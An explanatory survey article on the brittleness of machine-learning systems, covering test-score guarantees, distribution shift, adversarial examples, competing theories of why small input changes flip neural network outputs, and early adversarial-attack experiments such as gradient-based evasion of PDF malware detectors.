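# Brittleness of machine-learning systems to errors and attacks, and the trial and error by which they are developed

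## What brittleness means and what a test score promises

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence, is the tendency of a system to work well under the conditions its builders had in mind and to fail readily outside them. In the 1980s critics made this complaint about programs built from hand-written rules. Today they make it mostly about machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, and especially about deep learning, which uses large neural networks. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classifies images better than people do but labels a sloth a race car when someone adds a little carefully calculated noise to the picture. Nobody can prove beforehand how most networks in use will behave on such inputs. Their developers work largely by trying a design, measuring the result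 and patching what went wrong. One explanation is that no theory lets them predict how a design will perform.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. The kind with the highest score is the prediction. Between the input and the output, the numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the sum, often replacing any negative value with zero. Kohli and colleagues wrote in 2019 about networks with hundreds of millions of these weights, and the largest networks now have far more.

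Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers collect training examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and choose a loss function, which gives a large number when the network scores the correct answer low. A computer then works out the gradient of the average loss: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a little in the opposite direction and starts again:

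w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here w is the set of all the weights, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a hyperparameter (a setting that the developer chooses and the network does not learn). This procedure is called gradient descent. In practice, the computer estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that training twice on the same data can produce two networks that behave alike but differ widely inside, which makes it hard to debug them or to apply one network's safety assessment to the other.

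A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back part of the data as a test set and report accuracy on that. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of true and empirical error. The true error of a model h is the probability that h(x) differs from y when the pair (x, y) is drawn from the data distribution D, the source of all the inputs the model could meet. The empirical error is the share of a finite set of examples that the model gets wrong. Computing the true error requires knowing D, which is usually unknown, so developers use the empirical error on the test set as an estimate. This assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every training example, test example and later input is a separate random draw from the same D.

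### What the score guarantees

Under that assumption a test score carries a real mathematical guarantee. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent random quantities. With n test items, the true error lies within

√( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

of the measured error with probability at least 1 − d. For n = 10,000 and d = 0.05, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that gets 5% of such a test set wrong thus has a true error between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%, and the procedure that produced this interval misses at most one time in twenty. Neither the size of the network nor the way it learned appears in the formula. It is therefore wrong to say that deep networks come with no guarantee at all.

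The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so greater precision requires much more data. A thousand items give a margin of 4.3 points, and a margin of a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million. The formula also requires the developer to fix the model before looking at the test set. Somebody who compares 1,000 ready-made models on the same 10,000 items and reports the best needs a wider margin, about 2.3 points, because one of the thousand may have scored well by chance. The draws must also be independent, and 10,000 consecutive frames from a single car journey are so similar that they amount to far fewer than 10,000 draws.

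The guarantee applies to average performance. If a dangerous traffic situation occurs once in 100,000 inputs, a random test set of 10,000 items will not include it about nine times in ten, and failing every time it occurs lowers a model's average accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. Salay and colleagues raise the same problem with training data, in which safety-critical cases tend to be rare.

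The formula also gives no information about distributions other than D. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, observes that developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same pool of samples as the training set. The two sets therefore come from the same distribution, but the data the system later encounters in use may not. Statistical learning theory offers bounds on how high the test error is likely to go, but Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, note that engineers often ignore these bounds as too conservative, and that the bounds typically cover only points from the same distribution as the training data.

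### Three ways the assumption fails

One kind of failure comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a car's vision system may be trained on dry, sunny roads and then used in snow. If D changes to another distribution, the error can change by as much as the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This bound rarely helps. If a new camera leaves a recognisable trace in every picture, the distance is already at its maximum of 1, although a person might notice nothing.

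Corruption is an undirected disturbance of an input, such as blur, sensor noise or typing errors. Mathematically it is a special case of shift, and Lohn treats it as one. It is easier to study experimentally because a researcher can take a test set with known answers and gradually increase the blur, which nobody can do with a change of country or hospital.

A deliberate attack breaks the assumption in a different way. The attacker studies the model and picks an input because the model gets it wrong, so the input is no longer a random draw. What the attacker can achieve depends on what they know, what they may change and what resources they have, all of which are set out in a threat model. Mohseni and colleagues report that engineering guidelines class natural disturbances under safety and deliberate ones under security.

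Whether vulnerability to attack counts as brittleness is debatable. Lohn points out that any car enthusiast can drain a vehicle's brake fluid, yet nobody calls vehicles brittle for that reason. He adds that snow will not change the way it falls to defeat a classifier. His argument is strong when the question is how often a system will fail in ordinary use. But Kohli and colleagues use an artificial adversary to search for failures that could also arise without any ill will, and they report finding in minutes failures that random testing would have taken days to uncover or missed altogether. A successful attack shows that a failing input exists within the attacker's limits, but only data from use can show how often such an input will occur without an attacker.

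### Small changes, average cases and worst cases

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. To make "slightly" exact, researchers write the change as a list of numbers r, one for each pixel value, and set a limit ε on its size. If the model f classifies x correctly, then x + r is an adversarial example when

‖r‖ ≤ ε and f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers, and the choice of norm matters:

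- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two inputs: square all the changes, add them up, take the root.
- The L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.
- The L0 "norm", strictly speaking not a norm, is the number of values that changed at all.

In a grey image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 by all of these measures. Brightening 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each also has an L2 size of 1, but an L∞ size of only 0.01 and an L0 size of 10,000. The first change is a visible dot, while the second is nearly invisible. In the sloth example of Kohli and colleagues, the two pictures differ by at most 0.0078 in each pixel on the same scale, or two of the 255 steps of an ordinary digital image. The network labelled one picture a sloth and the other a race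 car, each with more than 99% confidence.

These limits are conventions. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that researchers use small norm balls (all the points within distance ε of x) because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to the same class. The region where the answer should stay the same is larger and less regular in shape. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees can move it far outside any such ball without changing what object it shows.

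The definition leads to two measures of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change the threat model allows, so one harmful change is enough to count an input as wrong. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 pictures correctly, but for 90 of those 95 some permitted change alters the answer. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 5%. Random noise of the same size might rarely produce one of the harmful changes, so a test that used it could miss nearly all of these failures.

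Robust accuracy is still an average over inputs, but an input counts as correct only if the system gets it right under the worst permitted change. Hoeffding's inequality would apply here too if that worst case could be checked, but checking it is hard. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each may stay as it is or move by one or two steps either way, there are more than 10 to the power of 100,000 permitted versions. Attack programs search this space selectively and can miss versions that cause errors. Every successful attack lowers the estimate of robust accuracy, but a failed attack may only have been weak, so attacks can give only an upper estimate. Goodfellow and Papernot similarly point out that testing establishes that at least n inputs cause failure, whereas security requires confidence that at most n do. That confidence requires a formal guarantee,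 which is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set.

Worst cases don't always involve invisible noise. Kohli and colleagues describe software agents that learned to find a goal in simulated mazes and, on average, did so as well as people. When the researchers searched for hard mazes, they found some surprisingly simple ones in which the agents failed completely. Mazes with a high failure rate almost never appeared in random samples, and they stayed hard after the researchers removed many of their walls.

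### Software without a written specification

A bug in ordinary software has a clear meaning. Kohli and colleagues define it as behaviour inconsistent with the specification, the statement of what a system should do. Lohn gives the example of automatic braking. In a conventional program, a designer decides how the car will respond to its radar and speed and writes that decision into code, which colleagues can review and test against the decision. With a learned system, the designer makes no explicit decision about the response. The system determines its response during use, after testing and certification have ended.

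Some tasks may be impossible to specify completely. Salay and colleagues examined ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic functions in road vehicles, which assumes that engineers fully specify each component's behaviour and can check each stage of work against that specification. Following an earlier analysis by Spanfelner and others, they ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Pedestrians can be any age, wear any clothing, push bicycles or be half hidden by parked vans. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that examples are needed to convey the rest. If so, a training set is the natural substitute for a specification, and perhaps the only one. But a training set is always incomplete, and fitting it perfectly shows only that a model is correct on those examples.

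Partial specifications are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest one, that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would let a developer filter out some false detections. Another comes from the condition for adversarial examples, that the answer must not change within a small ball around the input. An engineer can write this requirement down without defining a pedestrian, which makes it unusually convenient to test and prove, but it covers very little of what people want from the system.

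### The word "brittle" from expert systems to networks

The trouble with specifications and the word "brittle" both go back to expert systems, programs that tried to reproduce a specialist's skill with hand-written rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called such programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated and usually could not detect their own limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It scored on a par with experts in bacterial diseases when used as intended. But when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of untreated diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN did return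 "unrecognized response" when given the name of a bacterium it had no entry for. An ordinary image classifier cannot do even that, because it must divide its scores among the classes it has, and it can give one of them a very high score even when the image belongs to none.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, drew on McCarthy's passage and extended its criticism to large software in general, which they found brittle "when confronted by problems that were not foreseen by its builders". They added that working from a detailed specification had proved of little use in AI, whose problems are ill-structured by definition. Their remedy was CYC, a vast store of everyday facts and rules of thumb that a program could use when its specialized knowledge ran out. Lenat (1995) described the plan as writing a million axioms by hand so that machine learning could then take over.

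Learning from data was once proposed as a cure for brittleness, a fault that critics now find in systems that learn from data. In a 1986 chapter, "Escaping brittleness", the computer scientist John Holland proposed general-purpose learning algorithms for systems of rules. The algorithms would generate new rules while testing the existing ones. A book he co-wrote that year, quoted at the start of the introduction to Bull and Kovacs's *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, presented these "classifier systems" as free of the brittleness of most expert systems.

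Brachman and Levesque (2021) make that later charge explicitly in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*. They argue that systems trained on large amounts of data are equally prone to a failure well known from the 1980s, the inability to cope with challenges just beyond a system's expertise. They blame a lack of common sense in both cases. This diagnosis fits MYCIN and the cholera patient well, but it fits the sloth less well because the altered picture poses no unusual problem that wider knowledge of the world would help solve.

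In Lohn's definition, which is the most testable, a brittle component functions well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them. He doubts that deep networks do either. In 2020 the leading image classifiers still mislabelled more than one in ten test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even though those pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. That is far from functioning well by the standards of safety-critical engineering. He also argues that the networks' performance declines gradually outside the bounds, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's.

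Lohn's doubt about gradual decline is hard to settle. It is based on undirected changes such as noise and accents, leaving attacks aside, and it concerns averages over many inputs. Suppose a network's answer on each of 1,000 pictures flips from right to wrong at an exact level of blur, and that level differs from picture to picture. Overall accuracy would fall smoothly as blur increased, even though each answer changed abruptly. Measurements on individual inputs are therefore needed to tell whether a smooth decline in the average comes from gradual or abrupt changes in each case.

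## Theory: why a small change can flip a network's answer

When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, a common guess was that deep networks are too irregular, so that inputs that cause errors lie scattered among ordinary ones as the rational numbers do among the real numbers. Other researchers have since blamed too much regularity, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the training data, or too few examples and weights. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that the field still has no consensus.

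### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are too linear. Their argument starts with the simplest possible model, whose score is a single weighted sum of the input values. Suppose an attacker may move each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move every value by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then rises by

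ε · m · n

The limit ε on each value stays the same however many values there are, but the total effect grows with n.

A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. In this example, every weight has size 0.01, and an attacker moves each number by 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker uses the signs of the weights to make every change push the score in the same direction, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.017. The aimed change is 55 times as effective, although both alter every number by the same amount. In a photograph of 150,528 numbers, the ratio rises to 388. If the small picture's score lies 0.5 above the point where the answer flips, the aimed change flips it. Random changes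 would need a fluctuation almost 29 times the typical size to do the same, so noise is mostly harmless to such a model.

Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that developers choose units that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. If that is enough to make networks vulnerable, a very crude attack should work. It treats the network as linear around the given input x and makes one step:

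r = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here the gradient is with respect to the input values, and the weights stay fixed. The researchers tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, a visible change that still lets people read the digits. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Training the network on randomly disturbed digits hardly helped. It still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, depending on the noise used in training.

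The linear account also explains why an altered picture made to fool one network often fools others. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so the same direction of change misleads them all. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the maxout network's adversarial examples to a linear classifier, and when both models erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 54.3% when the researchers compared the maxout network with a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. This network still misclassified 55.4% of the digits when attacked directly, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. Deeper networks with such units proved hard to train. The researchers concluded that developers had favored models that are easy to train and, as a result, had ended up with models that are easy to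 mislead.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption of linearity in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network whose units replace negative sums with zero is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every border that a straight line between two inputs crosses. It found many regions between a picture and its attacked version, whereas strict linearity would put both in the same region. On one of their two image collections, a line in the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. Along the attack line, the gradient differed from its value at the original picture by more than 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the lines crossed up to five times fewer regions, so these networks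 were more linear than ordinary ones.

These measurements rule out strict linearity, but the argument that small changes add up can hold without it. The one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original picture, so its success means that this direction stays partly right along the path, even if the gradient changes in other respects. A perfectly linear model can also be robust. An attack moves its score by ε times the sum of the sizes of its weights, and if this sum is small compared with the distance to the decision boundary, no permitted change flips the answer. The fault is therefore better described as a large total sensitivity to the inputs than as being "too linear". Curvature also matters. Salvatore and colleagues note that the linear theory does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, do better than a single step. They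 also cite Tanay and Griffin (2016), who argued that linearity is not a sufficient explanation and that decision boundaries tilt towards the data along directions in which the training pictures hardly vary.

### How near the closest error must lie

A geometric explanation starts from the errors a network makes anyway. Suppose we add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of a picture's 3,072 values, and the network gets 1% of these noisy versions wrong. How far is a typical noisy version from the nearest one that causes an error?

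The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normally distributed points, limits how far a typical noisy version of a picture can be from an error. Of all regions that contain 1% of the points, a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary, lies farthest from the others. Its boundary is 2.33σ from the centre, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. So if 1% of noisy versions are errors, at least half of all noisy versions lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. The noise itself is much longer, about √3,072 · σ, or 55σ, because its squared length is the sum of 3,072 terms that average σ². With σ = 0.1, random noise moves the picture by about 5.5, but from there a well-chosen step of at most 0.23 reaches an error at least half the time.

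Reducing a network's error rate in noise lets the nearest error be only a little farther away. At an error rate of 0.1%, it can be at most 3.09σ away, and at one in a million, at most 4.75σ. To keep errors half the length of the noise away, a network would have to fail on fewer than one in 10^168 noisy pictures. This is why Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) titled their paper "Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise". Random noise and an attacker who knows which direction to go reach errors in the same region.

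*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar argument for data that lie on spheres in many dimensions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extends it to classes spread through a cube, which is the shape of the space of all possible pictures. Both arguments apply however the classifier works, but they require the classes to be spread widely enough, and real photographs may not be. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that pictures of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, noise has a length of about 4.5σ, so an error 2.33σ away would not be surprising.

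This objection does not apply to the calculation about added noise, because the experimenter makes the noise and knows its distribution. But the calculation covers noisy pictures, and attackers usually start from a clean one. If a network gets 1% of the noisy versions of a picture wrong and those errors lie beyond a flat boundary, the clean picture is 2.33σ from the boundary. If the errors instead fill everything outside a sphere centred on the clean picture, the sphere can have a radius of 57σ at the same error rate. A clean picture is therefore close to an error only if the boundary is fairly flat in at least some directions, which again depends on the network and not on high dimensions alone.

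### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any quantity computed from the input. A feature is useful if it points to the right class on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. A picture may contain faint patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in both the training and test data but that people cannot see. A network trained only for accuracy tends to use these patterns because they improve its predictions, and an attacker can then change its answer by altering them without changing what a person sees.

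Their best-known experiment trains a network on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take each training picture, choose another class as the target, and make a small change so that the network gives the target as its answer.
3. Label the altered picture with the target class. A picture that looks like a dog may now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

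The new network classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance, so the changes must have contained patterns typical of cats in general. If the attack had merely exploited accidental faults of the original network, the new network could have learned nothing useful about real cats. In one version of the experiment, the researchers always chose the next class on the list as the target, so the visible content of every picture pointed consistently to a wrong answer. The network still learned something that worked on normal pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got the same result.

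Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 by showing that adversarial examples need not contain real features of the data, though the original experiment had shown that some do. He made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on these pictures and their target labels did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Such attacks exploit faults of a particular network.

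Crawford and colleagues used this to sort attacks. They train four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random start, and compare the copies' average answers for the original and the altered picture. They scale the difference so that 1 equals the difference between the answers for two real pictures of the classes concerned. A value near 0 means that the alteration hardly changed the copies' answers, and the researchers call such an alteration an adversarial bug.

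The two kinds also behave differently when someone flips, crops, slightly rotates or recolours the altered picture. Ordinary attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time after these edits. Attacks designed not to fool the copies produced the target class only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the right answer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, very small changes were often bugs, while larger ones mostly altered features. Adversarially trained networks resisted the bugs well, and attackers needed considerably larger changes to alter the features those networks used.

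Crawford and colleagues state that this division assumes copies trained from different starts settle on similar boundaries. A fault that the shared design causes in every copy would look like a feature of the data. The researchers also expect a continuous range between the two kinds rather than a sharp line.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tried instead to remove fragile features by using a robust network to rebuild the training pictures. Ordinary training on these pictures gave some robustness. Crawford and colleagues found much less. With changes limited to 8/255, robust accuracy was 61.6% after adversarial training but 2.0% after ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures. They attribute the gap to fragile features left in the rebuilt data. The figures are equally consistent with the view that ordinary training creates weaknesses of its own, and only a cleaner removal of the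 features could decide between the two explanations.

### What robustness may cost

If fragile features carry information, a network that ignores them should lose some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise with an artificial task in which the answer is +1 or −1. Suppose, for example, that one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the answer 95% of the time, and that each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the answer plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the answer, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

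An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can shift the average from +0.03 to −0.03 and reduce accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. A developer can have 99.87% clean accuracy with almost no robust accuracy, or 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data will not remove this conflict, because it comes from the task.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which enough data can make a classifier robust, but robustness takes more data than accuracy. Each class is a normally distributed cloud of points in d dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with √d. For 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, but this indicates only the rough scale because the theorem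 also includes constants and logarithmic terms.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looked at the number of weights. They considered a model with p weights that fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels warrants. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the steepness of such a model, meaning the largest change in its output per unit of change in the input, is at least

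√( n · d / p )

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so n · d is about 154 million. With 50,000 weights, roughly enough to fit the labels, the steepness would be at least about 55. Reducing it to about 1 would require at least about 154 million weights. The law assumes that the inputs are spread out in the way the isoperimetric argument needs. Real pictures vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, so they may require fewer weights. The law also sets only a lower limit on steepness, so a large network may still be steep.

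In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) disputed that real tasks force a choice between the two. They found that pictures of different classes in common image collections lie more than 2ε apart, where ε is the usual limit on how much an attack may change a picture. In principle, then, a rule that gives each input the class of the nearest picture would make no errors on these pictures, because after a change of at most ε the original is still nearer than any picture of another class. They attributed the accuracy that robust networks lose on unaltered pictures to training methods that fail to find such a rule.

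Their measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only the distances between a finite number of pictures, and random samples in high dimensions are almost always far apart. Two random draws from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would typically differ by several units in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, while an attacker needs only 0.06. A sample from that task would therefore also look well separated, even though the conflict in it is real. Yang and colleagues do show that no known fact about these pictures makes a conflict unavoidable, and people's ability to recognise altered pictures supports this conclusion.

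In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the trade-off arises. They inserted rows and columns of constant pixels between the real pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures, which raised a network's clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. When they attacked the enlarged pictures, accuracy fell to zero. Resetting the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack brought it back to an average of 81.87%, so most of the damage came from changes to pixels that carry no information.

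Bai and colleagues interpret this as accuracy gained by losing robustness, but the original network had at most 0.11% robust accuracy to lose. The attacker also did not allow for the reset, so the recovery is not evidence of a working defence. The experiment does clearly show that a network can become extremely sensitive along directions in which the training data never vary, because training never penalises that sensitivity. This cannot be the whole cause either, because a 2019 study by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, cited by Salvatore and colleagues, found adversarial examples even among inputs that stay within the normal variation of the data.

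### Networks with random weights

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained convolutional networks, so their results do not depend on training data. Convolutional networks are common in image recognition and apply the same small set of weights at every position of a picture. Daniely and Mehalel prove that, for any fixed input whose values all lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the network's yes-or-no answer with probability at least 0.95. If most of the values are well away from zero, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. In general, the change needed to flip the answer cannot be smaller than this by more than a constant factor.

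"Most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights, and the theorem depends on these conditions:

- The weights come from a normal distribution, as at the start of training, and the network has learned nothing.
- The number of layers is a constant, and the network is large.
- The number of channels, the values stored at each position, does not grow much from one layer to the next and stays within limits that depend on the size of the picture.
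- The units' nonlinear rule is smooth, which excludes the common rule that replaces negative values with zero. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for it too.

The proof has three parts, and each holds with high probability. The output is at most some constant a in size. The gradient at the input has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. This proves the linear explanation in this setting, since the gradient stays nearly constant and many small changes can move the score.

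These random networks have learned no features, so a small change can flip a network's answer even without learned features. It is less clear how much of this result applies to trained networks. A random network has not learned to give right answers, and its outputs are close to zero relative to their sensitivity to changes in the input. A trained network can put a picture in the right class with 99% confidence, and the theorem does not explain why a small change should flip that answer too.

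### Classes that fill almost the whole space

Salvatore and colleagues asked which inputs a trained network would accept as, say, a cat. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from a picture of pure random noise, repeatedly follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", and stop as soon as it passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary with a quantity called the participation ratio:

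(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and D if the variance is equal in all directions.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real pictures of one class, it was about 10. A different method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the pictures. On ImageNet, a standard network's classes filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, gave equally high figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters, and both sets of samples looked like noise. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that their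 maxout network classified 98.35% of 10,000 pictures of pure noise as digits.

If the set of "cats" fills nearly all of the space, any picture of a dog should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues support this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The main part of the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is (D − d)/6, so the distance shrinks as d grows. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set of few dimensions to about 50 for one that has all 3,072. But an attack that changes every value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3, so the model explains why a set with more dimensions is nearer but not, by itself, why such an attack can reach it. In real networks, the measured distance does fall towards zero as the dimension rises.

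They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its classes and the further random noise lay from them, although nobody had trained the networks to have low-dimensional classes. The participation ratio was still about 250 in the most robust networks. Samples looked like recognisable animals only in the lowest-dimensional classes of robust networks, such as deer at 80 and dogs at 133 in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy.

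The link between dimension and robust accuracy is a correlation, and part of it may come from the method. Sampling starts from noise, which varies equally in all directions, and stops once the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the samples are still almost the original noise, so their participation ratio is bound to be high. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the samples moved from the noise. Adversarial training could also make a network less sensitive, which would both lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy. The simplified model suggests a mechanism, but showing cause and effect would take an experiment that lowers the dimension without adversarial training and then measures robust accuracy.

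The comparison with people is also uneven because it compares everything a network accepts with a collection of photographs, although people recognise a dog in drawings and noisy pictures too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 participants to choose between the two answers. Each classifier predicted a participant's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants predicted it at least 85% of the time.

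The average of about 50% follows from the design, because on every picture one of the two classifiers agrees with the participant and the other does not. The informative result is that none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the rest. Results from 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures, are more informative still. These networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This is compatible with Salvatore and colleagues' proposal that robustness requires low dimension, and with their finding that even the best networks are far from human levels. But it counts against treating high robust accuracy as a sign that a network has learned human categories.

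### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these accounts answer different questions. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026), a theoretical work without experiments, separates whether errors exist close to an input from whether a given attack can reach them. The isoperimetric argument and the dimension measurements address whether errors exist. Linearity mainly explains why attacks can reach them, often with one step along the gradient, when a blind search would fail. A network could be sensitive because it uses fragile features, have a fairly flat boundary for the same reason, and classify a huge range of noise as cats, all at the same time.

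The accounts conflict when someone presents one of them as the only cause. Random networks have adversarial examples even though they have learned no features, and the experiment with mislabelled pictures shows that attacks on trained networks often change real features.

Further experiments could help distinguish between the remaining claims. If fragile features are the main cause, ordinary training on data that contain none of them should produce robust networks. If the geometry of noise is the explanation, reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% should move the nearest errors about a third farther from clean pictures, from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. A much larger or smaller gain would mean that the boundary is not flat. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks should close as examples and weights increase if Schmidt, Bubeck and their colleagues have found the main obstacle,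 but it should persist if real tasks resemble the one that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

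## Experiments with deliberate attacks

Researchers who attack a network first choose a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and may change. For instance, the attacker might know every weight and be allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8/255. For each test picture, the researchers then search for a permitted change that makes the network's answer wrong. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can use the network's gradients to guide the search, while a black-box attacker sees only the network's answers. Because a search can miss a change that would work, attacks give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and a more thorough search can bring that estimate closer to the true value. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) runs 20-step searches from three random starting points and keeps the worst outcome for each picture.

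### The first demonstrations

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and detectors of malicious PDF files. The PDF detectors counted keywords. Deleting parts of a malicious file might stop it from working, so the researchers let the attacker only add keywords. An attacker who followed the gradient of the detector's score could usually get a malicious file accepted after adding a few keywords. The researchers also tested an attacker who did not know the detector and trained a substitute on similar data. Changes that fooled the substitute often fooled the real detector too.

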